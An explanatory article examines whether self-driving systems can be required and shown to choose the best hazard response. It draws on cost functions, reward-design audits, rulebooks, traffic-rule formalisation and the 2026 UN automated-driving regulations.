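# Can a self-driving system be required, and shown, to choose the best response to a hazard in real time?

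## What would it mean to require the best response to a hazard?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving in the conditions its makers designed it for. Companies already run such systems on public roads. A demanding safety requirement for them would be to choose the optimal response when a hazard arises, and to keep reassessing that choice as conditions change. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm unless the vehicle responds well, such as a patch of ice or an oncoming truck.

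The requirement has two parts. The system must choose the best of all the actions the vehicle could take now, and in the seconds that follow it must keep checking whether that choice is still the best and drop it if not. A system could meet either part without the other. It could choose perfectly and then carry out a plan that is out of date, or it could reconsider fifty times a second and choose badly every time.

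Responding to hazards is part of an automated driving system's (ADS's) job. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the car industry's standard vocabulary, includes crash avoidance among the functions of any ADS. How such duties are worded is also a current concern for regulators. A UN vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global regulations for these systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

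### Four seconds at a junction

*Autonomous Driving is Hard* (Bin Firoz, 2025), from the University of York, describes a car approaching a junction at 10 mph, 4 seconds from its turn, with a truck oncoming. The car can accelerate and complete the turn, or it can stop. It must begin accelerating within 2 seconds or begin stopping within 3. After 1 second, a motorbike that had been hidden comes into view. After 2 seconds, stopping is the only safe option left, and after 3, under the scenario's deadlines, there is no safe option.

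At 10 mph a car covers about 4.5 metres a second, so all this happens within some 18 metres of road. The deadlines also depend on assumptions, and so does the set of options that an "optimal" response has to beat. If the car has to halt before the point of its turn, braking that starts at the 3-second mark leaves about 4.5 metres, which requires a deceleration of a little over 2 m/s². A car on dry tarmac can brake about three times as hard. So 3 seconds may be the deadline for a gentle stop, for a wet road, or for a car that loses part of a second before its brakes take effect.

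At the start, with only the truck in view, the best response may well be to accelerate, since the car clears the junction and nobody waits. Bin Firoz describes turns of this kind as a trade-off between waiting longer and accepting more risk. One second later the motorbike is in view, and accelerating may be the worst thing the car could do. Accelerating at the start was therefore the wrong choice given what was actually on the road, but not given the information the system had. Anyone who puts "optimal" into a rule has to specify which of those judgments counts, and a formal definition of optimality has to state the information it assumes.

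Waiting to learn more has a drawback too, because the option to accelerate expires in the meantime. A car that brakes at time zero meets both deadlines without comparing its options. That response is safe by the scenario's terms, but it may not be the best one. Most of the difficulty in the one-sentence requirement comes from this difference between a safe response and the best response.

The system's policy is the rule that maps its information to an action. To compare actions, engineers need a cost function, a formula that gives each outcome a number. A collision might be assigned a million, a hard stop ten, and a few seconds of waiting one. The best action is then the one with the lowest cost, so changing the numbers can change which action is best. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner whose cost function has several terms, each with a whole-number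 weight from 0 to 10. A language model resets the weights from a description of the scene and, if there is one, a user's request. That request could therefore change which manoeuvre at the junction counts as "best".

Where the requirement applies depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. A manufacturer could deal with the York junction by leaving turns across traffic out of the ODD. The requirement would then not apply to that turn, because the system would never make it.

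### Which decisions the requirement covers

Bin Firoz sorts driving decisions into three levels by the length of time they cover. Strategic decisions, such as the choice of route, cover minutes to hours. Tactical decisions, such as whether to merge, overtake or give way, cover seconds to minutes. Operational decisions, such as braking or correcting the steering, cover milliseconds to seconds. Whether to turn or wait for the truck is a tactical decision, and how hard to brake is an operational one.

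A route that avoided the junction might have been better than either option, but a duty to respond well to a hazard covers only driving on the route already chosen. The official definitions also separate driving from route choice. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains in a page revised for the 2021 SAE vocabulary that the "dynamic driving task" excludes strategic effort. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) likewise describes an active ADS as performing all tactical and operational functions.

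Bin Firoz considers the tactical level the hard one because it depends so heavily on perception. Software may confuse a pedestrian with a cyclist, place someone on the pavement who is actually in the road, or miss an object entirely. If the software fails to detect the motorbike when it comes into view, the policy will rank its options, perhaps flawlessly, for a road without a motorbike. The levels also depend on each other, so a tactical decision to stop after 2.9 seconds is no use if the brakes need another half second to respond.

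### Where the choice comes from

In older self-driving software, engineers wrote much of the policy by hand. They split the task into modules, for instance one to detect objects, one to predict their movements and one to plan a path. Newer systems rely on learned controllers, which are components, usually neural networks, that learn from training data how to map inputs to driving actions. An end-to-end system takes this furthest, using a single network to turn sensor data into driving actions.

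Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives Tesla and Wayve, a British start-up, as current examples of the end-to-end design. Wayve trains a single model for the entire driving task. Tesla scrapped its older modular code, and its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a reason that also applies to cost functions: "codifying human values was really difficult." If engineers cannot write down the values behind good driving, they can train a network to learn them from examples, but then they no longer have a formula to inspect.

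Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes a driving system with three separate components in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A fast sensor-fusion encoder turns camera, lidar and radar data into a representation of the objects around the car. A slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same three components, so the design was still current this year.

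The contrast is real but smaller than the marketing suggests. Waymo trains its parts together, so an error in the final decision leads to corrections in all of them. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that "end-to-end" describes a training method, not an architecture. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but the newsletter could not find out how it works.

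A self-driving system is easier to check if engineers can inspect the outputs of its intermediate stages. Suppose the car accelerates into the motorbike's path. In a modular system, an engineer can look at the list of detected objects. If the motorbike is missing, perception failed. Otherwise, the fault lies in a later module. A single network produces no such list unless its designers add one, so the engineer has only the sensor data and the bad decision to examine.

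### Pursuing a goal and passing a test

An objective is what engineers train or program a system to pursue, while a requirement is something the system can pass or fail. The wording "shall choose the optimal response" confuses the two.

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) sets them side by side in one piece of mathematics, the constrained Markov decision process. The designer looks for a policy π that solves

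$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{while} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

Here *s* is the state of the world at step *t*, *a* is the action, *r* is a reward (a cost with its sign reversed), *c* is a penalty for danger alone, the two γ's are discount factors that usually give later moments less weight, and *d* is a limit. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over all the drives the policy might produce.

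*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) specifies a reward function for a learned overtaking policy. The speed term runs from −1 at the lowest permitted speed to +1 at the highest, and the comfort term penalises abrupt changes in acceleration and steering. The danger penalty includes a continuous measure of the risk around the car.

The left-hand expression is an objective. No score on it counts as a pass, because a better policy might always exist. The right-hand expression sets a limit, so it has the form of a requirement. But it is a weak requirement here because it limits only an average, so a policy can stay under *d* across thousands of drives and still hit this motorbike.

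Engineers who write requirements distrust words like "optimal". NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for goals. Its checklist of unverifiable terms includes "safe", "maximize", "minimize" and other words ending in "-ize", which would include "optimize". By that standard, the one-sentence requirement is a goal, even though it uses "shall". NASA also asks for tolerances on performance values, which suggests fixing the requirement by stating how far a response may fall short of the best one.

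Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe the same mismatch in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. People who prove things about software usually state their aims as true-or-false properties, while people who train networks state theirs as costs or rewards. Converting a property into a cost or reward is fairly easy. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does it by giving each requirement a function that measures how badly a vehicle violates it. For "complete the route within a time budget", the measure is the percentage of the route completed. A car that completes 99% of the route gets a near-perfect score but fails the requirement. Converting a score back into a pass or fail requires a threshold, which somebody has to choose and defend.

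By its own account, Waymo pursues better driving in training but does not make the best response a condition for release. In training, the system receives rewards and penalties in simulation, and a separate model, the "Critic", flags driving that it rates as suboptimal so that engineers can generate better alternatives. On the road, a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories that the learned model produces. Waymo says its condition for releasing a new version is that its safety framework confirms "the absence of unreasonable risk".

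### What a check would involve

A specification states required behaviour precisely enough to decide whether a given behaviour meets it. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, by proof, exhaustive search or test. Seshia and colleagues describe formal verification as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The result is a yes or a no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the system breaks the property.

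Their example of a property for driving is that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This is easy to state without describing what happens inside the learned parts. The environment is harder to describe because, they argue, engineers may not even be able to list the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic. A "yes" means little if the model of the York junction omits hidden motorbikes, but if the model lets them appear anywhere at any moment, hardly any car that moves will pass.

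A checker can tell from a recording of what the car did whether it kept a minimum distance. If the rule instead required the car to choose the optimal response, the checker would also have to work out how every alternative would have ended, when a truck driver and a motorcyclist might have reacted differently to each.

Even a successful proof would not show that the specification was the right one. Validation means showing that the specification captures what the real world needs. *TraCeS* (2025) gives the example of a designer who adds a penalty for time spent outside the lane, even though a pothole or an animal can make leaving the lane the right response. A car that minimises that cost function might hit the animal and still pass verification against the same function.

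Learned costs need correcting too. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) describes a planner that samples trajectories the car could follow, scores them with a cost learned from data and selects one that scores well. In one illustration, the planner needs an external penalty, added to the learned scores while it runs, to respect a traffic light. The planner also compares only the trajectories it has sampled, so even the best of them could be worse than a manoeuvre it never considered.

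A manufacturer brings such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the UN's draft rules rely on this approach and set no single performance figure. If a manufacturer claimed in its safety case that its cars always choose the best response, an assessor would ask three questions. Can anyone define "best" exactly enough that two engineers with the same recording reach the same verdict? Can anyone prove that a controller learned from data meets that definition? Can anyone check that the system reassesses its choice while it still has another option?

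## Can "best" be written down precisely enough to check?

Decision theory supplies a standard definition. The optimal action is the one with the lowest expected cost, given what the system knows:

$$a^{*} \in \arg\min_{a \in A}\; \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\,C(\tau_{H}) \mid I, a\,\right]$$

*A* is the set of actions the car can take, *I* is the information it has, and *M* is a model of how the vehicles and people around it behave. *H* is the horizon, the length of time the calculation covers, and τ is everything that happens on the road in that time. *C* is the cost function, and 𝔼 is an average over the futures the model allows. If the car will get to choose again within the horizon, the average has to include those later choices.

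The same formula measures how bad a wrong choice is. An action's suboptimality gap is its expected cost minus the expected cost of the best action, so the best action has a gap of zero. A tolerance of the kind NASA asks for would limit this gap.

Engineers who train a car by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, usually speak of maximising a reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats rewards and costs as equivalent, so a flaw in one is also a flaw in the other.

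### What has to be fixed first

Someone has to choose all five ingredients before the definition has any content, and each of them can change which action comes out best.

The set of possible actions is harder to specify than it looks, because restricting it can create a dilemma. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a test at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Experimenters simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, both creeping towards the car, which was doing 9.5 m/s. The collision was unavoidable only because the experimenters had also capped braking at 3.5 m/s². At that rate the car needs about 13 metres to stop, but at 7 m/s², roughly what dry tarmac allows, it would need about 6.5.

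The horizon matters just as much. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) gives about 10 seconds as the usual horizon for a motion planner. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) shows examples with a prediction horizon of 2 seconds. At the York junction, where the car is 4 seconds from its turn, a 2-second horizon would end before the car reached the truck's path, so accelerating would carry no collision cost.

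Which response is best also depends on how other road users are assumed to react. In the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the other vehicles keep to their paths whatever the car does. On a real road, a planner that assumed this would overestimate the danger of pulling out in front of drivers who would brake. Assuming that everyone always brakes would lead it to underestimate the danger, with worse results.

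### Right at the time, wrong in hindsight

An action, such as accelerating at the York junction, can be optimal given the information *I* and still end badly, because the formula averages over all possible outcomes and only one occurs. If the best available action carries a 1% chance of a collision, a car that takes it in a hundred such situations will have one collision on average, even if it chooses correctly every time. Neither a crash nor a crash-free drive therefore proves whether the car followed the rule. To judge the choice, an investigator needs a record of what the system had detected and estimated at the time.

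*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, York, 2022) presents Decision Safety Analysis, a five-step method built around this difference between belief and reality. Analysts first list the features of the environment that matter to a decision, then identify each point where the system must decide and the options it has there. Next, they combine every option with both the real state of the world and the state the system believes to be real. They then work out how each combination would end and write requirements to deal with the dangerous ones.

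Their worked example is a small robot that delivers packages in a university building. It is approaching a blind corner with an object in its path, and it can carry on, slow down, take another route or stop and wait. If the robot knows about the corner, taking another route is the correct decision, and stopping is "safe but inefficient". If it takes another route without knowing about the corner, the analysts mark the outcome as safe but based on a mistaken understanding. Someone who judged only the outcome would give the robot full credit for a lucky choice. The opposite mistake can also be dangerous, because a robot that stops suddenly for a corner that isn't there may cause an accident.

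The analysis produced 32 safety requirements. To check it, the York team also did a full conventional hazard study, which uses a list of guide words to identify what could go wrong at every step of a task. That study ran to 834 lines and added no requirements for the robots. This is encouraging, but it comes from one robot system in a building its operators control. The analysis method can also find only hazards involving features that someone put in the description of the environment.

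Osborne and colleagues sorted options into hazardous and safe, which did not require a cost function. "Stop and wait" passes that test even when a better option exists. A requirement to choose the *best* option also needs a ranking of the safe options, and of the hazardous ones when no option is safe.

### Brake or swerve: an illustration

In an example with invented numbers, a car can brake or swerve. Braking is certain to cause a minor collision, with a harm of 1. Swerving avoids that collision but has a 5% chance of causing a severe one, with a harm of *w*. The expected harm is 1 for braking and 0.05*w* for swerving, so swerving is the better choice only if *w* is below 20.

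If the engineers know only that the probability lies between 4% and 6%, the threshold, which is 1 divided by the probability, could be anywhere from about 17 to 25. If a severe collision has a cost of 20, swerving has an expected cost of 0.8 at a probability of 4% and 1.2 at 6%. Two engineers who agree on every cost but estimate the probability at 4% and 6% would therefore disagree about whether to swerve. For any *w* in that range, estimation error can change which action counts as "best".

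Better data would help, but collecting enough would be slow. Estimating a 5% probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 trials under the same conditions, and emergency swerves don't recur that often under the same conditions.

The mistake at least adds little expected harm. Across the disputed range, the expected harm of swerving runs from about 0.67 to 1.5, so neither action has a suboptimality gap above 0.5, or half a minor collision. A rule with a tolerance of that size would accept both actions, whereas a rule that demanded the optimum would reject one of them, with noise determining which. That seems a good reason to write a tolerance into any such requirement.

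Using averages is itself a choice. A designer who ranked actions by their worst case would compare 1 with *w* and brake whenever *w* was above 1, regardless of the probability.

None of this determines what *w* should be. Knox and colleagues propose measuring every outcome in money. American government agencies already use a "value of statistical life" to weigh small changes in the risk of death against other costs, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. If the minor collision costs $10,000 and the severe one kills one person, *w* is 1,160. Swerving is then optimal only if its chance of going wrong is below about 0.09%. The proposal gives *w* a value, but engineers must then estimate a much smaller probability.

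### An audit of published rewards

Knox and colleagues also looked at the numbers that researchers had chosen. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied 10 of them closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. Then they applied eight "sanity checks", simple tests that any sensible reward function should pass.

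One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten reward functions contained enough detail to score both, and seven of those nine scored the crashing car higher.

Another check applies the brake-or-swerve calculation to a different choice, with staying parked as the certain option and driving as the gamble. The auditors calculated how often a car could crash before a given reward function would score driving no better than staying parked. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for crashing halfway. Driving and staying parked score the same on average when half the trips end in a crash, which works out at one crash every 15 km.

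For comparison, they estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. The most cautious of them would still approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to the standards of real roads.)

They also found that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which means rewarding the car for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. This speeds up learning, but it can change which policy is best. One paper penalised lane changes, so a car trained on its reward would lose points for moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. All eight research teams that described their process had tuned the reward, and with it their definition of good driving, by trial and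 error until the car drove acceptably.

One defence of the low crash penalties is that too high a penalty early in training may teach the car that it is best not to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, so that the final reward function describes what people want. The training aid should be separate from the definition of good driving, and none of the eight closely studied papers that used reward shaping described that separation.

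The nine scored functions come from research papers from 2017 to 2020, so they do not show what any company uses on the road now. More recent papers suggest that the problem persists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls effective reward design an open problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticizes researchers for combining several objectives into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them. According to *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), experts still generally write driving rewards by hand, from intuition.

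Some goals are hard to score even when the designer is careful. For example, if progress towards the destination is scored as the share of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway does as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The auditors say they would much rather use the second service. They also found no research on how to measure whether one scoring function serves the people it affects better than another.

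### Weights based on ethical principles

A designer could start from principles instead of tuning. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) does this for the distribution of risk. Its planner generates many possible trajectories and, for each one, calculates every road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on mass, speed, angle and point of impact, but deliberately leaves out age and gender. The planner then discards trajectories above a maximum acceptable risk, unless no others remain, and picks the remaining one with the lowest cost-function value. It repeats this at every time step.

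Under normal conditions, the cost of a trajectory has terms for risk, comfort and progress. The risk term is itself a sum:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

*J_B* is the average risk over all road users, and *J_E* measures how unequal their risks are. *J_M* depends only on the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely. *J_R* gives less weight to the risk to people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. The weights *w* set how much each principle counts.

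The principles can conflict. Suppose one trajectory gives two road users risks of 1% and 3%, while another gives both of them 3%. The second trajectory makes one person worse off and nobody better off. But it equalises the risks, so the planner will choose it if the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk and the other terms are the same. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer can avoid it by keeping *w_E* small, but that again means tuning the weights. Tolksdorf and colleagues report that the original paper set off a debate of this kind, in which critics argued that some of its principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

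They themselves object that the planner uses only the car's own estimate of risk. A car may detect enough room to cut in from another driver's blind spot, while that driver has no idea it is there. They therefore compared planners that counted only the risk to the car, only the risk to others as those others would perceive it, or both. They ran 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. In one example, the car that counted only its own risk turned left ahead of another vehicle, while the cars with the other two settings stopped and let that vehicle pass.

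Counting both kinds of risk, rather than only the car's own, lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. These figures are the planner's estimates, not crash rates, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were about the car. Still, although all three planners were minimising risk, the choice of whose risk to count was enough to change the manoeuvre.

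### Ranking rules instead of weighing costs

Censi and colleagues avoid most weights by ranking rules. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a course of events violates it, with zero for full compliance. A "rulebook" is a set of such rules with an order of priority. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

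The ranking of rules does not have to be complete. Suppose there is a stationary obstacle in the lane. The car can stay stuck behind it, squeeze past within the lane with too little clearance, or cross the lane marking and pass at a proper distance. "Don't get stuck" ranks highest, but nobody has ranked "stay in lane" against "keep your distance". Both ways of passing are then better than waiting, but neither is better than the other. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage because manufacturers can decide details that don't matter to whoever wrote the specification. But it also means there may be no best response until someone completes the ranking.

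In the test with two suddenly appearing vehicles, changing how the rules ranked collisions changed which vehicle the planner hit. One vehicle was driving the wrong way in the car's own lane, and the other was oncoming in the opposite lane. When the rules treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved and hit the oncoming vehicle, because that path gave the car more distance to brake and so a lower speed at impact. When the rules treated collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than collisions caused by others, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle. The physics and the available information were the same in both cases, and each choice was optimal under the rules used.

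If the planner compares expected violations, strict ranking in effect makes *w* infinite. With "avoid severe collisions" ranked above "avoid minor ones", the planner will always brake in the brake-or-swerve example. It will accept a certain minor collision to avoid a possible severe one, whether the chance of the severe one is 5% or one in a million.

Taken literally, a rulebook that ranks human safety first would never let the car leave its parking space, since every trip carries some risk. Thresholds prevent this. In one of the nuTonomy experiments, a path violates the clearance rule only if it comes within a set distance of an obstacle. All paths that stay farther away tie on that rule, and the car chooses among them using lower-ranked rules. The threshold therefore sets the trade-off between safety and progress, and someone has to choose it or, as Censi and colleagues suggest, learn it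 from data.

The company's production code had about 15 rules at the time. They estimated that covering all the road rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200.

### When the rules of the road conflict

Many of those rules already exist in traffic law, and researchers have translated some of them into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. "Never enter on red" becomes

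$$\Box\,(\text{red} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{enter})$$

where the box means "at every moment". Software can check a recording against a formula like this. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, lists formalisations of the rules for interstates and for intersections from the research group of Matthias Althoff. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, did the same for dual carriageways and evaluated their formulas on a public dataset. They describe the original rules as fuzzy and poorly defined, so part of the work was a legal study of what the rules mean.

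Traffic rules written as formulas are the most checkable material in the subject, but they do not define a best action. A formula separates compliant behaviour from non-compliant behaviour without ranking the options within either group, which is a serious gap when every option breaks a rule. Robohub's *Perfecting self-driving cars*, by researchers at Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh, notes that rules in the highway code can conflict directly, so a car has to ignore at least one. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) proposes to find such conflicts in advance by modelling each rule as a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks attached, and running the models in parallel. Finding a conflict does not determine which rule the car should break.

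D'Amato and colleagues think American law already has an answer for conflicts between traffic rules and safety. Many courts accept a defence of necessity, which lets a driver break a rule to avoid a real and imminent harm if there was no reasonable alternative and the harm avoided outweighs the harm caused. A Texas court has held that leaving one's lane is not an offence if it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed. From this they derive a hierarchy in which the system must first keep its duty of care to every road user, then actively avoid harm, then follow the traffic code. They say this leaves "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate".

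They also reject cars that simply minimise total harm. Such a car might aim for a cyclist with a helmet instead of one without, because the first is more likely to survive. Cars also can't predict the results of a collision several seconds ahead accurately enough to make that choice.

In the brake-or-swerve example, their hierarchy counts any collision as harm, whatever its severity, so *w* disappears and a 5% chance of a collision looks better than a certain one. But the car may swerve only if that does not breach its duty of care to somebody else. If the 5% risk falls on an oncoming cyclist, the answer depends on whether a 5% risk is a breach. To make the duty checkable, they propose a minimum distance around the car, which depends on things like its braking ability, the road surface and the "reasonable expectations" of other road users. An engineer can measure a distance, but setting the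 minimum still requires a judgement about what is "reasonable", which the distance was supposed to replace.

### The trouble with "reasonable"

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) argue in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that "best" is hard to specify because a reasonable course of action is very difficult to write down as a set of requirements, even though people expect one from a human decision-maker and can usually recognise it. People will still hope that a system with only a minimal picture of its surroundings does the right thing, but it is unclear what "right" would mean in that case.

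They also point out that engineers have tools for specifying desirable behaviour, but that there is less work on what a system should do once that behaviour is no longer possible, which matters a lot for hazards. Their example is a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect the problem but cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier from now on, drive only in easier conditions or come to a halt.

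This argument is strong against a complete specification of reasonable driving and weaker against a partial one. Esterle and colleagues turned some fuzzy rules into formulas, and a "reasonable and prudent" following distance can be written as a number of metres that depends on speed. But hazards tend to fall in the part that nobody has specified. The York junction with the motorbike in view is one example, and a car with weak brakes at the same junction would be a harder one.

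### Agreed, not true

Perhaps a cost function could work like a speed limit, which a government sets, drivers know and a camera can check. In that case, searching for the correct value of *w* is a mistake, and people need only agree on one. Censi and colleagues take a similar view of their rankings. They say that priorities involving safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after an informed public debate, not from engineers. Geisslinger and colleagues likewise treat the maximum acceptable risk as a question for society, and note that speed limits already set it implicitly.

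This seems right as an answer about values. A verdict is possible even when people disagree about how bad a severe collision is, just as drivers can be fined for speeding even when people disagree about the ideal speed.

Even if a regulator fixes *w* at 20, the verdict in the brake-or-swerve example still depends on whether the probability is above or below 5%. That probability is a fact about the road, which the regulator cannot decide. The regulator could also prescribe a model for estimating probabilities, so that two engineers with the same recording would calculate the same number and agree on the verdict. But a model, unlike a weight, can be false. A car could choose the best action every time according to the model and still hit more people than the model predicts.

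It is also harder for people to know what they are agreeing to with weights than with speed limits. Everyone understands 50 km/h, but nobody can tell from a list of weights that it gives a crash a higher score than a parked car, and presumably nobody intended that in those seven reward functions. People would also have to agree on test cases and check the function against them before adopting it, much as Knox and colleagues did afterwards. The agreement would also change over time. Robohub describes perfect driving as something that legal, cultural and technical experts will keep redefining, so a car could pass one year and fail the next with the same software.

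Any agreement would probably leave some choices unranked. The parties might agree that harm to people outranks damage to property, but not on how much extra clearance justifies crossing a lane marking. In rulebook terms, they would have a partial order. The requirement could then be that the car must not take an action when a higher-ranked one is available. This is weaker than "choose the best", since several actions may pass. Two engineers could apply it to the same recording and get the same result if they also used the same list of available actions, horizon, model of the other road users and log of what the car had detected.

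## What do laws and standards require instead?

The UN, the EU, Britain and Germany all have rules that require an automated car to respond to hazards well enough, usually by comparison with a human driver, but none requires it to choose the best response. The manufacturer must also be able to show how it makes good enough responses likely.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical rules for cars, adopted two sets of rules for ADSs: Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. There are two because countries differ over who checks a new vehicle. In the EU an authority approves it before sale, while in the United States the manufacturer certifies it. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty and is for countries where an authority approves vehicles. The global regulation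 falls under a 1998 treaty, which lets each country decide how much of the regulation to put into national law, according to the law firm Sidley. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text.

Regulation No. 185 is not in force yet. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but in a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls No. 185 a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object during a six-month period that runs to the end of January 2027.

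Sidley quotes three duties from the January draft. The car's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". The ADS must detect and respond to objects and events that are relevant to its driving. When a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS "shall aim to mitigate its severity". These duties probably remain in the adopted text. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum, lists the changes to the draft in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). They are mostly changes to numbering and punctuation, plus some to fallback requirements and data recording.

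At the York junction, a car that accelerates into the motorbike's path breaches the first duty. A car that stops and waits complies, even when the road is clear. The second duty requires a response but does not specify which one.

The third duty comes closest to requiring the best response, since "mitigate" implies a comparison between collisions. But it requires the system only to aim to mitigate. A car that ends up in the second-least severe collision may still have met that requirement, so an investigator would need evidence of the system's aim, such as its cost function, to prove a breach. The duty also applies only once a collision is unavoidable. In the brake-or-swerve example, swerving avoids any collision 95% of the time, so the duty may not apply, and the other two duties don't determine whether a certain minor collision is better than a 5% chance of a severe one.

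The draft has no numerical performance limits. According to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The UN has therefore chosen a good-enough standard for the car, with most of the detailed requirements applying to the manufacturer's processes.

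Even the question of whose safety counts came up late. In May the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the drafters postponed the matter to a July meeting. The draft already listed animal behaviours among the things a car may encounter, so the dispute was about whether animals should count as road users. In a cost function, it would be about how much weight to give them.

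### Who is the competent and careful driver?

According to Connected Automated Driving's summary, the draft's central principle is that an ADS must pose no unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Nobody has measured how well such a driver performs, and the drafters have decided not to describe one.

Regulators are writing a guidance document. In May 2026 the UK proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept of a human driver as a comparator. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records this proposal and summarises a fuller version, tabled at a July meeting, which treats the human driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Under the fuller version, a manufacturer could compare its system with a mathematical model of a driver, define the behaviours it expects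 of a competent driver and check for those, or combine the two. No approach is presumed better. A manufacturer that uses data on real drivers should select and interpret them appropriately.

UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says the forum will discuss the guidance in November and may adopt it in March 2027. The guidance is meant to explain the rules without adding obligations, so two manufacturers could define a competent driver differently, pass different comparisons and both comply.

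Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, objected to this before the vote in comments to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It accepted a hypothetical human driver as a starting point but called it insufficient without objective criteria. Manufacturers need such criteria to certify a car, and NHTSA needs them to check that certification when something goes wrong. Consumer Reports also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless somebody independent assesses them. In its survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted looser standards.

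The objection is especially strong in the United States because, as Sidley notes, federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. It would be hard to write "at least as good as a competent and careful driver" into such a standard, and harder still to write in "the best response", which requires a cost function as well as a comparison.

The drafters' approach has some merit, though. A fixed model of a driver would be easy to check, but engineers could tune their cars to it, and any mistake in the model would become law. An earlier UN regulation includes such models, with mixed results.

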